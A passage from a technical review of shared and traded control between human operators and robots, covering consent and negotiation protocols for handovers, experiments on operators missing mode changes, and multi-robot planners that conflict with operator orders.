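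Suppose a box blocks the doorway a rover is heading for, and the automation sends the operator a takeover request. An operator who clicks to dismiss the alert has acknowledged the request but may not have looked at the video yet. If the software treats the click as consent, it may hand control to someone who doesn't know about the box.

The automation also needs a readiness check. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues point out in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* that after a period of human control, a robot lacks information about what the human has changed and which parts of the task are complete. If the operator has pushed a box aside and driven through a doorway, the automation has to update its map and plan before resuming control. Otherwise it may turn round and drive through the doorway again.

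### Consent from the side that did not ask

Owan (2019), in *A Learning Approach for Extending Human-Robot Collaboration to Manufacturing-Specific Tasks*, built a protocol in which either side may propose transferring control and the other has a limited time to consent. A remotely operated arm had to insert a peg into a hole in a confined space, a stand-in for assembly work inside an aircraft wing. The automation located the hole with a camera on the arm and estimated the probability that the peg would hit the material around the hole. It was set to favor operator control when this probability exceeded 0.2 and automatic control otherwise. The operator asked for control by pressing a button on the hand controller.

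| Proposal | What counts as consent | Time allowed | Without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator asks to take control | Collision estimate above 0.2 | 0.1 s | Operator takes control anyway |
| Automation asks to give up control | Operator presses the button | 1.0 s | Arm holds its position |
| Operator asks to give up control | Collision estimate of 0.2 or less | 0.1 s | Operator keeps control |
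| Automation asks to take control | Operator's button is not pressed | 1.0 s | Operator keeps control |

The arm also holds still during the one-second wait for the operator to accept, so the automation stops moving it before the operator has agreed to take over.

Owan compared this protocol with full autonomy and with teleoperation in 300 runs, 100 with each method. Some runs had normal conditions, and some had poor lighting, which made the camera miss the hole. In others, the camera was initially pointed at a handwritten letter O about the size of the hole, which the automation misidentified as the target.

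| | Autonomy | Teleoperation | Traded control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, normal conditions | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Success, poor lighting | 3% | 91% | 97% |
| Success, false hole | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Mean time, normal conditions | 11.1 s | 23.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Mean time, poor lighting | 10.7 s | 24.6 s | 20.3 s |
| Mean time, false hole | – | 23.9 s | 26.2 s |

In Owan's comparison, traded control was about as fast as autonomy when the automation worked and about as reliable as teleoperation when it failed. This is good evidence for switching control between operator and robot, but weaker evidence for requiring consent, because Owan did not test a system that switches without it. The results are also counted by run rather than by operator, so they may depend heavily on one skilled operator.

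A separate test shows that the consent procedure prevents rapid switching of control. With the procedure turned off, the operator and the automation both tried to give control away, rather than take it as in the usual conflict. Control passed back and forth 50 times a second, as fast as the controller could switch, and the arm received commands that jumped between the two sources.

An unanswered request was sometimes harmless. In about a quarter of the normal runs, the automation briefly lost sight of the hole and asked the operator to take over. The operator never accepted in time, so the arm waited until the camera found the hole again, and then the automation carried on. In the runs with the false hole, the automation was confident but wrong. It kept requesting control after the operator had taken it, but the protocol left the operator in charge each time, which stopped the automation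 from acting on its mistake.

### Concession as a deadline approaches

Owan's protocol allows only a yes or no answer, whereas in a negotiation by concession the two sides exchange offers and gradually ask for less. In the usual sequence, which Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann describe in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, one side makes an offer, and the other works out how much the offer is worth to it and then either accepts or makes a counteroffer. If there is a deadline, each side can lower its demands as the deadline gets closer.

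Suppose a rover will reach a turn-off in ten seconds. The operator wants a detour of 4 m to read a sign, and the automation's plan has none. A detour of x metres is worth x/4 to the operator and 1 − x/4 to the automation, so the two values add up to 1. Let the operator's demand after t seconds be 1 − 0.05t and the automation's be 1 − 0.01t². The operator concedes steadily, while the automation concedes slowly at first and then faster. They can agree once their demands add up to no more than 1.

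| Time | Operator demands | Automation demands | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 s | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 7 s | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| 7.8 s | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The two sides agree after 7.8 s on a detour of 2.44 m. If the automation conceded more slowly, with a demand of 1 − 0.004t², the demands would still total 1.1 at the deadline, and the rover would reach the turn-off without a decision.

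Control of the wheels is harder to divide than a detour because only one side can have it. Each side holds out until its demand falls to the value it places on the other's preferred outcome. If the operator wants to stop at the sign but values driving past it at 0.2, and the automation wants to drive past but values stopping at 0.3, the automation concedes after 8.4 s. The operator would have held out for 16 s, well past the deadline. The result depends as much on the shapes of the curves as on which side is right about the sign, and the designer chooses one of those curves.

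The operator's concession curve is unknown. Researchers in Karlsruhe have worked on this problem since *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* proposed that a driver and an assistance system negotiate as equals. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020), each negotiator estimates the other's behaviour from its offers and adjusts its own behaviour. Experiments in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* showed that automation built on two models of this kind had benefits over existing approaches.

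In 2022, researchers applied negotiation theory to EMICS and compared the result, NEMICS, with the original. The experiment suggested that NEMICS avoids conflicts for control. Operators using NEMICS also had fewer collisions and found it less intrusive. Part of the drop in conflicts probably follows from the design, because agreeing on a switch with the operator beforehand leaves the operator less to reverse. The drop in collisions is more informative, since fewer reversals alone would not guarantee fewer collisions.

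### Negotiating a path without a deadline

Some disagreements have no natural deadline. Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann designed their method for a hospital robot that walks patients to examination rooms while they lean on its arm. The robot may want to keep to the right of the corridor while the patient wants to cut the corner, and this disagreement can last the whole walk. An artificial deadline would make the robot behave in ways the patient could not understand.

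One robot negotiates with a patient over a short stretch of movement at a time, estimating the patient's wishes from the force on its arm. It keeps to its own path if the patient gives way easily, and gives way more often if the patient holds firm. Ordinary tit-for-tat would do the opposite, and if both sides held firm they might never agree.

Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, applied negotiation to a robot arm that helps people get out of bed. Their method estimates the person's stubbornness from how hard and how long they push, and from how far the motion differs from what they seem to want. In simulations where the person's preferred path lay up to 13 cm from the robot's, the total force over time was 15.6 N·s with negotiation, compared with 27.2 and 28.9 N·s for two settings of an existing method in which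 each push bends the robot's future path. The existing method also made the path oscillate.

The simulation used a formula to calculate the person's push in proportion to the distance from the preferred path, so real users might behave differently. When the simulated person stopped pushing, the robot returned to its original path. This is a weakness in the agreement, because a patient who relaxes when the matter seems settled would lose the concession.

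Varga and colleagues tried a simpler kind of concession on their simulated point mass. At each step, the automation moves its target toward the human's by a fraction λ of the remaining gap, and λ grows with the measured conflict. The targets converge and the commands stop opposing each other. In the published formula, the conflict measure never falls below 0.5, so the automation closes at least a third of the gap every second even if the two commands agree. The human concedes nothing, so the method is closer to slow operator priority than to negotiation. It also requires the automation to know the human's target exactly.

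### A robot that insists or yields

People can also negotiate with a robot by watching whether it gives in. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, by Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, studies a robot arm that sometimes steers toward a different goal from the user's. The robot estimates the user's adaptability, the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal after recognising it. With an adaptability of 0.75, only about 6% of users would still be keeping to their own goal after two steps, while with 0.25, 42% would be after three.

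The robot's reward was 11 for reaching the better of two goals and 10 for reaching the other. Each step of open disagreement with the user reduced the reward by up to 0.32. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, about three steps of disagreement would therefore cancel the better goal's advantage. If the user kept steering the other way, the robot lowered its estimate of their adaptability and went along with them. The joystick never moved the arm directly, so the robot always decided how the arm moved, and it yielded only because disagreement reduced its reward.

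In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the "better" one. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with one that always followed the user's choice, and the third with one that always went for the better bottle.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people took the robot's bottle first on their final attempt, and 12 did so at least once in three attempts. With the robot that always yielded, 15 of 17 people kept to their own choice every time. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the robot that never yielded, and not significantly less than the one that always yielded.

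Two features of the experiment probably made persuasion look easier than it would be elsewhere. The participants had to clear both bottles anyway, so they lost almost nothing by changing the order, whereas an operator who wants to read a sign has a reason to resist. The experimenters also told the groups with the adaptive robot and the obedient robot that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not give this warning to the group whose robot never yielded, which may explain some of the distrust.

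The method also depends on the robot correctly identifying the better goal. When the robot is wrong, it leads adaptable users, but not stubborn ones, to the worse goal. Like the hospital robot, this one yields most to the users who resist most, so users who discover this have an incentive to resist whether or not their objections are sound.

### Deciding whether to ask

Software can also work out in advance whether a handover is worth the wait. According to Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, strategies for transferring control weigh the quality of each side's decisions against delays and the cost of coordination. In a simple form, the automation should ask if

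(operator's chance of success − automation's chance) × cost of failure > cost of waiting and handing over

A rover has to cross a bridge where getting stuck would delay it by ten minutes. If the bridge is snowy and the automation succeeds 70% of the time and the operator 95%, the operator would save 0.25 × 600 = 150 s on average, before counting the wait for a reply. The rover should therefore ask for help even if a reply takes a minute. If the bridge is clear and the success rates are 98% and 99%, the operator would save only 6 s on average, so the rover should cross without asking.

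The snowy bridge example comes from *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026), which adds the operator's engagement to the calculation. If engagement is declining, the robot may wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, taking into account how each choice will affect engagement later. An otherwise worthwhile question may not be worth asking if it makes the operator slower to answer the next one.

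In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose a car that simulates its decisions in advance to find situations it will not be able to handle. The car can then warn the driver earlier or choose a route that makes the handover unnecessary. They planned to test this in a driving simulator.

With enough time, people and robots can negotiate in ordinary language. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot and a person discuss who should do each step of a task, and either may propose, accept or decline. The robot weighs its own ability at each step against the person's estimated willingness to help. In trials with 18 people and a physical robot, it completed tasks significantly more successfully than a language model alone or standard methods of dividing up the work, and users had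 a better experience. These negotiations settle who acts next, so they avoid the harder problem of handing over control while the robot is already moving.

### How negotiations break down

A deadlock occurs when neither side concedes enough, as with the slower demand curve at the turn-off. It can also occur when the automation waits for the operator to release the wheels while the operator waits for the automation to request them. Unless the protocol has a time limit, nothing in it ends the wait.

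A transfer can also fail halfway. If the operator accepts control but the link drops the message, the operator is steering a robot that does not respond. In the reverse case, the automation hands over and stops planning, but its notice never reaches the operator, so neither is driving and the operator thinks the automation still is. Extra confirmations reduce the risk, but the link can lose those too. It is safer to store a single record on the robot of who has control, show that record to the operator, and stop the robot if the new holder sends nothing.

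Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to someone is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. They write mainly about software agents that manage calendars and email, but a robot operator has the same problem under more time pressure. If EMICS had asked before each change it made in the building experiment, the operator would have had to answer about every 100 s during the search. They may soon press "accept" out of habit, without looking, and the readiness check would then no longer show whether they are ready.

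### Time to negotiate and what silence means

Owan gave the operator one second to accept control, ten times the lower limit he assumed for human reaction time. In the runs with poor lighting, where the automation always asked for help, the operator missed that deadline more than half the time, despite already sitting at the controls with no other task. One second is therefore too short to rely on, though the result does not show how long the late answers took.

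A negotiated handover has to fit the following into the time before the hazard:

time for the request to arrive + operator's response + time for the answer to return + time to stop or turn

A rover moving at 1.0 m/s reaches a wall 2 m away in two seconds. If the link has no delay and the operator takes 1.5 s to respond, half a second remains for braking. If the link takes one second each way, the round trip alone uses the full two seconds, so the answer cannot arrive in time. Negotiation suits decisions that allow more time, such as who should drive through the next doorway or when to go back for charging.

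Stopping the robot can allow time to negotiate a handover, but this is not an option for vehicles that cannot stop safely. Owan's arm could wait indefinitely because nothing happened to it while it held still. However, the automation stopped the arm without requesting the operator's consent, so the machine had priority over the command that mattered most at that moment.

A time limit therefore needs a default outcome, which determines who has priority. Owan's operator could take control 0.1 s after asking, whether or not the automation agreed, so the operator had priority in that direction after a short delay. Owan generalises the rule to systems with more than two agents, where only a higher-ranking agent that wants control can force a trade and all other trades need consent. Wiehr and colleagues let their system take over if the driver does not respond, which gives the machine priority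 after a warning. Even Schneider, Shen and colleagues, who want neither side to have final authority over a path, expect that one of them will need it where time and safety are critical.

The operator has to know what happens by default as well as the handover procedure, because doing nothing can have opposite effects. With Owan's button, an operator who did nothing refused control when the automation tried to hand it over, but consented when the automation tried to take it.

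## What single-robot experiments show about operators' understanding

In the battery-failure experiments at ISAE in Toulouse that Tessier and Dehais describe, the effect of letting go of the joystick depended on the robot's mode. In manual mode, only the joystick moved the robot, so it stopped when the operator let go. In supervised mode, the robot followed its own plan, and the joystick overrode that plan only while the operator was using it. A low battery switched the robot from manual to supervised mode while the operator was driving, and most operators did not notice.

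### A low battery near the target

In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) had 13 French defence staff, all with experience of operating robots, operate a real ground robot outdoors. They sat in a closed room and saw the robot's surroundings only through panoramic video. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target with a short message on each side. Near the target, it prompted the operator to take over with the joystick and compare the two messages, which were legible only from within 1.5 m.

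While the operator was doing this, an experimenter triggered the low-battery event, and the safety procedure required the robot to return to base by the shortest route. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message below it, the mode display flashed "Supervised" twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base".

The robot still followed the operator's commands while the operator held the stick over, but drove away toward the base when the operator let go. Nine of the 13 operators kept taking control back to finish with the target. All nine said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the battery warning or the other changes on the screen. They had 50 s to notice them. The other four said they had noticed the failure quickly, and they let the robot leave.

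Most of the operators missed the change even though they had been trained. Each had practised for 20 minutes in both modes. The experimenters had explained four possible failures, including a low battery, and had each operator practise detecting and handling all of them. They told the operators to let the robot return immediately if its battery was low, then checked that they had understood. The operators therefore had both of Mauro's remedies for automation surprise, training and a display.

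The nine were probably right about some of the robot's behavior. After letting go of the stick a few times, they must have seen that the robot obeyed while they held the stick and drove off when they didn't, which accurately describes a momentary override. But they did not know that the mode had changed, or why, so they could not tell a deliberate return to base from a fault.

### Perseveration and attentional tunnelling

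Perseveration means continuing an action after the situation has made it inappropriate. Attentional tunnelling means concentrating so hard on one source of information that people miss others, such as alarms. Tunnelling can cause perseveration, but people can also persevere when they fully understand the situation.

Dehais and colleagues recorded where the operators looked and how fast their hearts beat. The table gives the averages during the battery failure.

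| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats/min | 3.21 beats/min |
| Operators who looked at the battery display | 0 | 4 |

The gaze data support what the operators said, since none of the nine looked at the battery display. The gap between the groups was also small in absolute terms. Over 50 s, the shares work out to about two seconds of looking away from the video for those who persisted and about nine for the others.

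Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict with the robot caused stress, which narrowed the operators' attention. The experiment only partly supports this. The four who let the robot go had stopped driving, so they were free to look around and had less reason to be tense. They had also spent less time looking at the video before the battery failed, which may be why they noticed the warning. The other nine had spent a growing share of their time looking at the video since the start of the mission. A comparison run without a battery failure could have shown how much of the narrowing came from the conflict and how much from driving close to a target. The heart-rate data do suggest that the conflict had some effect, because the nine were already driving by hand before the failure and their heart rates rose further after it.

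Tessier and Dehais describe an attempt to detect tunnelling automatically, using an index based on gaze and heart rate. They show results for two operators, only one of whom understood the conflict. The index reached its highest level for both during manual driving, before the battery failed. It fell again only for the operator who understood, and only after the conflict ended. Software that reacted to this index alone would also have interrupted an operator who was merely concentrating.

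### Removing the video picture

If operators overlook alarms because they are staring at the video, another alarm elsewhere on the screen may not help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried removing the video instead. They used the same robot, task and training, with 12 people in a control group and 11 who received the remedy.

When the battery failed, the software blanked the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then restored the video with the explanation on top for another three. All 11 participants who saw this sequence noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing, and 10 let it return. The other kept working on the target for the remaining 50 seconds, believing the battery would last. In the control group, 8 of 12 kept working on the target.

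Tessier and Dehais give a slightly different count for what appears to be the same experiment. They report that 9 of 11 gave control back immediately and that the other two thought they had enough time. The remedy looks effective with either count. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as the published one would arise by chance about 1% of the time, or 4% with the lower count.

It is less clear which part of the remedy worked, because the software also stopped the robot while the remedy ran. The robot could not roll away for those seven seconds, so the operator had nothing to correct and could read the message without interruption. The explanation also appeared where the operator was already looking, and the same text over a live picture might have been enough. Separating these effects would require more groups, such as one whose robot stopped without any change to the picture. There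 is some evidence that the blank screen itself had an effect, since 9 of the 11 operators looked at another part of the screen during the first second, before any explanation appeared, 5 of them at the battery display.

The timing was also ideal, since the remedy started at the moment of failure. Outside an experiment, software would have to detect whether the operator had missed a warning, and a mistake would blind the operator mid-manoeuvre. Dehais and colleagues want to reserve the method for highly hazardous situations in which ordinary alerts have failed.

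### Whether the two papers share participants

The control group of 2011 and the 13 operators of 2012 may be largely the same people. Tessier and Dehais cite both papers but describe only two experiments, one with 13 people and a second with 11. In both papers, four operators without the remedy let the robot return. Adding up the two papers' results, which would give 17 of 25 operators who persisted without the remedy, may therefore count most of these people twice.

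The published averages are also consistent with an overlap in participants between the two papers. If one 23-year-old who persisted and looked at three areas of the screen were added to the 12 controls, the resulting group would match the 13 in average age and in the average number of areas they looked at. However, the standard deviation of years in education is 1.86 for the 13, which is too small if they include all 12 controls, whose standard deviation is 2.27. Neither paper mentions shared participants, so an overlap is likely but not certain.

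It is safer to count the result once, as 9 of 13. Even if those 13 were a random sample of robot operators, the true rate of persistence could be between about 39% and 91%. An overlap would also weaken the test of the remedy. The 2011 paper reports random assignment to the two groups, which would be hard to reconcile with a control group from an earlier experiment.

Both papers also rely on a single event, which each operator experienced once. The other three failures in the training could not cause a conflict between operator and robot, and were included to keep operators from expecting a low battery. All three warnings were visual, so the results do not show whether operators would have noticed a spoken message. Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues report in *Momentary lapse of control* that safety analyses have found perseveration among operators in many critical domains, but how often it happens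 with other robots and other warnings remains unknown.

### Asking operators whether they understood

The Toulouse researchers asked operators what they had noticed and compared the answers with gaze data. This tests only indirectly whether the operators knew whose command was in force, but most other studies have relied on ratings alone.

In the Birmingham study of trust and shared understanding, Chiou and colleagues had 20 people drive a simulated robot through the same search task five times. Ten used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control. After each run, they rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they had accurately perceived the robot's intentions, and that the robot had accurately perceived theirs. With mixed initiative, the average rating for understanding rose from 4.15 after the first run to 4.80 after the last, and trust in the robot rose from 4.60 to 4.90.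 With human initiative, neither rating changed significantly.

The study therefore measured trust and self-rated understanding, and nobody compared the ratings with what the robot was doing. A person who is mistaken without realising it will rate their understanding highly. The users who thought they were steering Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm after it had taken over might well have given such a rating. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* reports that participants in the Birmingham study also got better at the task from run to run, and people may think they understand a robot simply because the task is going well.

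Participants probably knew which mode was active, because the software announced every change, but they could have been wrong about what would trigger the next change. Chiou and colleagues point out that their questions did not separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions to switch modes.

Of the more recent studies, *SPIRIT* (2026) comes closest to testing whether operators know who has control. It asked 15 participants whether they felt aware of how much control they had. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) asked users of a real robot whether they felt in control, and *Sharing but Not Caring* also assessed perceived control, which is different from knowing who has control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the handles of a two-armed robot gave a tactile cue when the robot intervened. The experiment tested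 emotion and performance in 30 people, so it did not establish whether they could tell from the cue who had control.

### Who starts the switch

An operator who presses a button to change the level of autonomy knows that it is changing and in which direction, but has to find this out when the robot makes the change. The battery failure in Toulouse is an extreme example, because the robot changed mode when its operator was least likely to look at the mode display.

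In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, operators rated their own situation awareness higher when they made the switches themselves. Situation awareness can include knowing where the robot is and what is around it. The study also measured trust, workload and performance, but not specifically whether operators knew who was in control. Making the switches may have kept them informed about that, or they may equally have learned more about the office because they were paying closer attention to it.

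Asking the operator first is a compromise between the two. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes an early version of a robot that began a manoeuvre by itself whenever it judged it was stuck. Most users felt a high level of control, but some were confused, and video recordings showed that the manoeuvre could lead to "a fight for control". The researchers then changed the software so that the robot asked permission first. The paper reports no comparison of the two versions, so it is unknown how much the change helped.

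### Joystick vibrations as a sign of confusion

Bruemmer and colleagues also looked for signs of misunderstanding in operators' behavior. In the robot's "safe" mode, the operator drove and the software used machine priority to prevent collisions, slowing the robot and stopping it about 5 cm from an obstacle. If the operator kept pushing toward the obstacle, the joystick vibrated. The researchers counted these vibrations as errors and took them as a sign that the operator had not understood why the robot would not go further.

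Operators may misunderstand why a robot has stopped at a doorway. The doorframe moves out of the camera's view before the robot reaches it, so the operator sees only the next room and believes the robot is already through. When the robot stops to avoid hitting the frame, the operator sees nothing in its way.

To give operators the information that the robot was using, the researchers built a three-dimensional view of its map. Sixty-four visitors to a science centre then used the robot to explore a maze for three minutes in safe mode, half with this view and half with video.

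| Average | 3-D map | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick vibrations | 11.00 | 14.29 |
| Changes in joystick position | 1,057.50 | 1,229.07 |
| Felt in control (1 to 10) | 7.22 | 7.06 |

The two groups explored about the same amount of the maze, so measuring only performance would have shown no benefit from the map. The drop in vibrations suggests that operators with the map gave fewer commands that the software refused, though part of the drop may be because they moved the stick less. A vibration also does not necessarily indicate a misunderstanding, because an operator who understands the rule perfectly may nudge the stick to check whether the way is clear yet. At best, the vibration count measures whether operators knew about the obstacle, not whether they knew that the software could overrule them.

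In another experiment, 20 teams of six people operated one robot together. Teams averaged 25.1 vibrations in safe mode and 16.8 in a "shared" mode, in which the robot drove and yielded temporarily to the joystick. Teams in shared mode also finished sooner, in 466.8 s instead of 641.1 s, so the rates were almost the same, at 2.2 vibrations per minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode. The lower total is therefore weak evidence that shared mode made the robot easier to understand.

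### An alert that discouraged intervention

Operators may also take over because they cannot tell whether a robot has a reason for standing still. Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied this in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* with 24 participants, who watched three to nine recordings at a time in place of live automated vehicles. Participants could pass a vehicle to another operator if they thought it needed help, but they never drove one themselves, so the experiment did not test conflicts between their commands and the automation's.

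When a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, the border of its picture normally turned amber, which meant that the stop was probably temporary. Bogg and Birrell left out this alert for one vehicle in the last event of each session. Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both for vehicles that needed no help and for those in situations designed to prompt an intervention. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

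The alert thus reduced both unnecessary and useful interventions. It seems to have reassured people in general rather than helped them tell when to intervene. The alert was missing only at the end of a session, so tiredness or practice may also have contributed. Text messages from the vehicles were a better guide. Participants responded to 92% of requests for help, and when a vehicle sent no request, they left it alone 94% of the time.

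These figures measure decisions to intervene, which are a form of performance. A participant who left a vehicle alone may have understood the stop, or may only have thought it looked normal because of an amber border. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see. One participant explained that the stop became harder to believe was deliberate as the wait grew longer.

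Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should send a message when all is well and none when it is unsure, since people are more likely to step in when an expected message is missing. This could work while the link is reliable, but if the link failed, the operator would also receive no message from a vehicle that was driving normally.

### Why good performance does not show that the operator knew the rule

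When the operator and the automation issue the same command, the arbitration rule makes no visible difference. If both command a rover to drive forward at 0.5 m/s, it does so under operator priority, under machine priority and in a blend with any weights. If the commands agreed throughout a mission, an operator could complete it quickly and without a collision while being wrong about which rule was in use, because the mistake would matter only once the commands differed.

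Succeeding when the autonomous commands conflict with their own also doesn't prove that operators understand the arbitration. They can adjust their input until the robot does what they want, as some users did with Aronson and Short's misdirected assistance, without being able to say how the software combines the commands.

A good result may also come mostly from the automation. In the first experiment by Bruemmer and colleagues, 107 visitors to a science exhibition had one minute to find five objects, with no chance to practise driving beforehand. Those in shared mode found an average of 2.87 objects, compared with 2.35 in safe mode. The researchers took this as evidence that the robot could navigate better than its operators, but the scores don't show how well those operators understood the robot.

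In the Toulouse experiment, operators' performance could be better or worse than their understanding of the robot would suggest. If the researchers had scored only how quickly operators read the two messages on the target, someone who never noticed the battery could have scored higher than someone who noticed and let the robot leave. The operator who saw the explanation but carried on knew what the robot was doing, yet counts as a failure because the instructions were to let it go.

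Researchers could test operators' understanding more directly by interrupting the task at an unexpected moment, hiding the screen and asking what the robot will do next. They could ask "What will the robot do if you let go?", because the answer differs between modes and they can check it against the software. Asking "Who is in control?" would not have exposed the problem in Toulouse, because an operator holding the stick to one side could correctly answer "I am" in either mode. Researchers would have to ask sparingly, since an operator who has heard the question once may start watching the mode display.

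## What multi-robot experiments show when one operator commands a team

When one person commands several robots, whether a robot carries out an order can depend on the others. A planner that divides up the work may give the robot a different task a few seconds later. Formation-keeping may pull the robot back to its place in the group, or the robot may leave its course to avoid a neighbour. An order can fail even when all the software is working as designed. The operator has less attention for each robot, so may not notice for some time.

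### A drone that keeps turning back

Suppose four drones are searching an area, and the operator sends one of them to a new site 300 m away where someone has reported smoke. The operator considers the site four times as valuable as the sector the drone was searching, but the planner is still set to cover as much unsearched ground as possible. It multiplies each option's value by a weight of 1.0 for the objective the operator has selected and 0.05 for the others. Clare, Cummings and colleagues used these weights for most of their planner's objectives in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*.

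| Selected objectives | Score for visiting the site | Score for returning to the sector | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | Return |
| Area coverage and the operator's search tasks | 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | Visit |

With only area coverage selected, the planner would not leave the drone alone unless the site were more than 20 times as valuable as the sector.

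If the drone flies at 10 m/s and the planner replans every ten seconds, the drone gets 100 m toward the site before the planner recalls it. If the operator takes five seconds to notice and repeat the order, the drone is by then only 50 m out. Five seconds later it reaches 100 m and the planner recalls it again, so it never gets more than a third of the way to the site. If the operator spends ten seconds looking at another drone after a recall, this one returns to where it started.

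This is the same conflict for control that EMICS produced over the hazard sign. Overriding the drone itself would not end it if the planner regains control as soon as the operator lets go. The operator could reserve the drone, so the planner has to divide its sector among the other three. This guarantees the operator control, with the usual drawback that the drone does nothing if the operator forgets it. The other remedy is to change the planner's objective, but the operator has to know that the objective is causing the conflict.

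### Vehicles that bid for tasks

Some systems avoid this conflict by not letting the operator command individual vehicles. In OPS-USERS, a simulator for teams of uncrewed vehicles, the operator requests a task, such as searching one corner of the map, and the vehicles hold an auction for it. Each bids the amount by which the task would improve its plan, and the highest bidder wins, even if the operator had another vehicle in mind. The vehicles may also swap tasks later without waiting for the ground station. The work still gets done, but an operator watching one drone could mistake a swap for a failure.

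In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had 31 people use this system to find and track moving targets. Each person supervised two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone in three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could accept the plan or try to add tasks by dragging them into a triangle on the screen.

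If the planner could not fit a task in, the task popped out of the triangle. An operator might respond by allowing a longer time window if time was short, waiting for a vehicle to refuel if fuel was short, or raising the task's priority if it conflicted with higher-priority tasks. However, the operator could not tell which of these would work just from seeing the task pop out.

Only nine of the 31 operators consistently reviewed plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine with one operator who accepted every plan and never added a search task without being asked. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. They found up to 50% more targets and searched up to 30% more ground, though their advantage in ground covered disappeared when prompts came every 120 s. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, tasks the planner already handled well.

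The comparison shows that good operators can improve on the planner, but it leaves out the 22 people who performed worse. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, probably analysed the same experiment. They found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes toward drones, so some of them may have distrusted the planner from the start rather than misunderstood a particular decision.

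### Changing what the planner optimises

Clare and colleagues gave some operators a way to fix the problem in the drone example by letting them choose the planner's priorities. Thirty people each supervised four vehicles in OPS-USERS for two 20-minute missions. One group had a planner with a fixed objective, a second could select one of five priorities at a time, and a third could select any combination. The priorities included covering area, doing the operator's own search tasks and tracking known targets.

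When an operator selected area coverage as the only priority, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks. In one mission, operators were told to cover as much ground as possible, then after five minutes to conduct search tasks in two parts of the map. If an operator had created those tasks but forgotten to change the priority, the vehicles would have flown elsewhere.

| | Fixed objective | One priority at a time | Any combination |
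|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of priority per mission | – | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target while this was forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Operators who could combine priorities were significantly more confident than the other two groups, and they answered questions about the mission more accurately than operators with the fixed objective. Operators limited to one priority had to keep switching to get an acceptable plan, which Clare and colleagues think increased the chance of error.

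Some operators could not work out what the planner was doing. One complained that it "would not assign tasks" while some vehicles were "seemingly idle". These vehicles plan several tasks ahead, so one that looks idle may have a task scheduled for later, but the operator did not have this explanation. Another participant, who could combine priorities, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things," so more control over the objective did not always make the planner's decisions understandable. Clare and colleagues point out that participants had learned the system in 45 minutes and knew little about its algorithm, and they expect the same of future operators.

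Operators can also accept the planner's decisions too readily. According to *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, people who often played video games tended to overtrust the planner. The system performed 10% better with gamers the researchers had primed to trust the planner less than with gamers primed to trust it more. Someone who trusts the planner completely may never check whether a task they requested is in the plan.

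### One steered robot among its neighbours

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to the robots near them, without a central planner. A common way to combine this coordination with an operator's command is to add the two:

vᵢ = k × Σ(xⱼ + dᵢⱼ − xᵢ) + uᵢ, summed over the neighbours j of robot i

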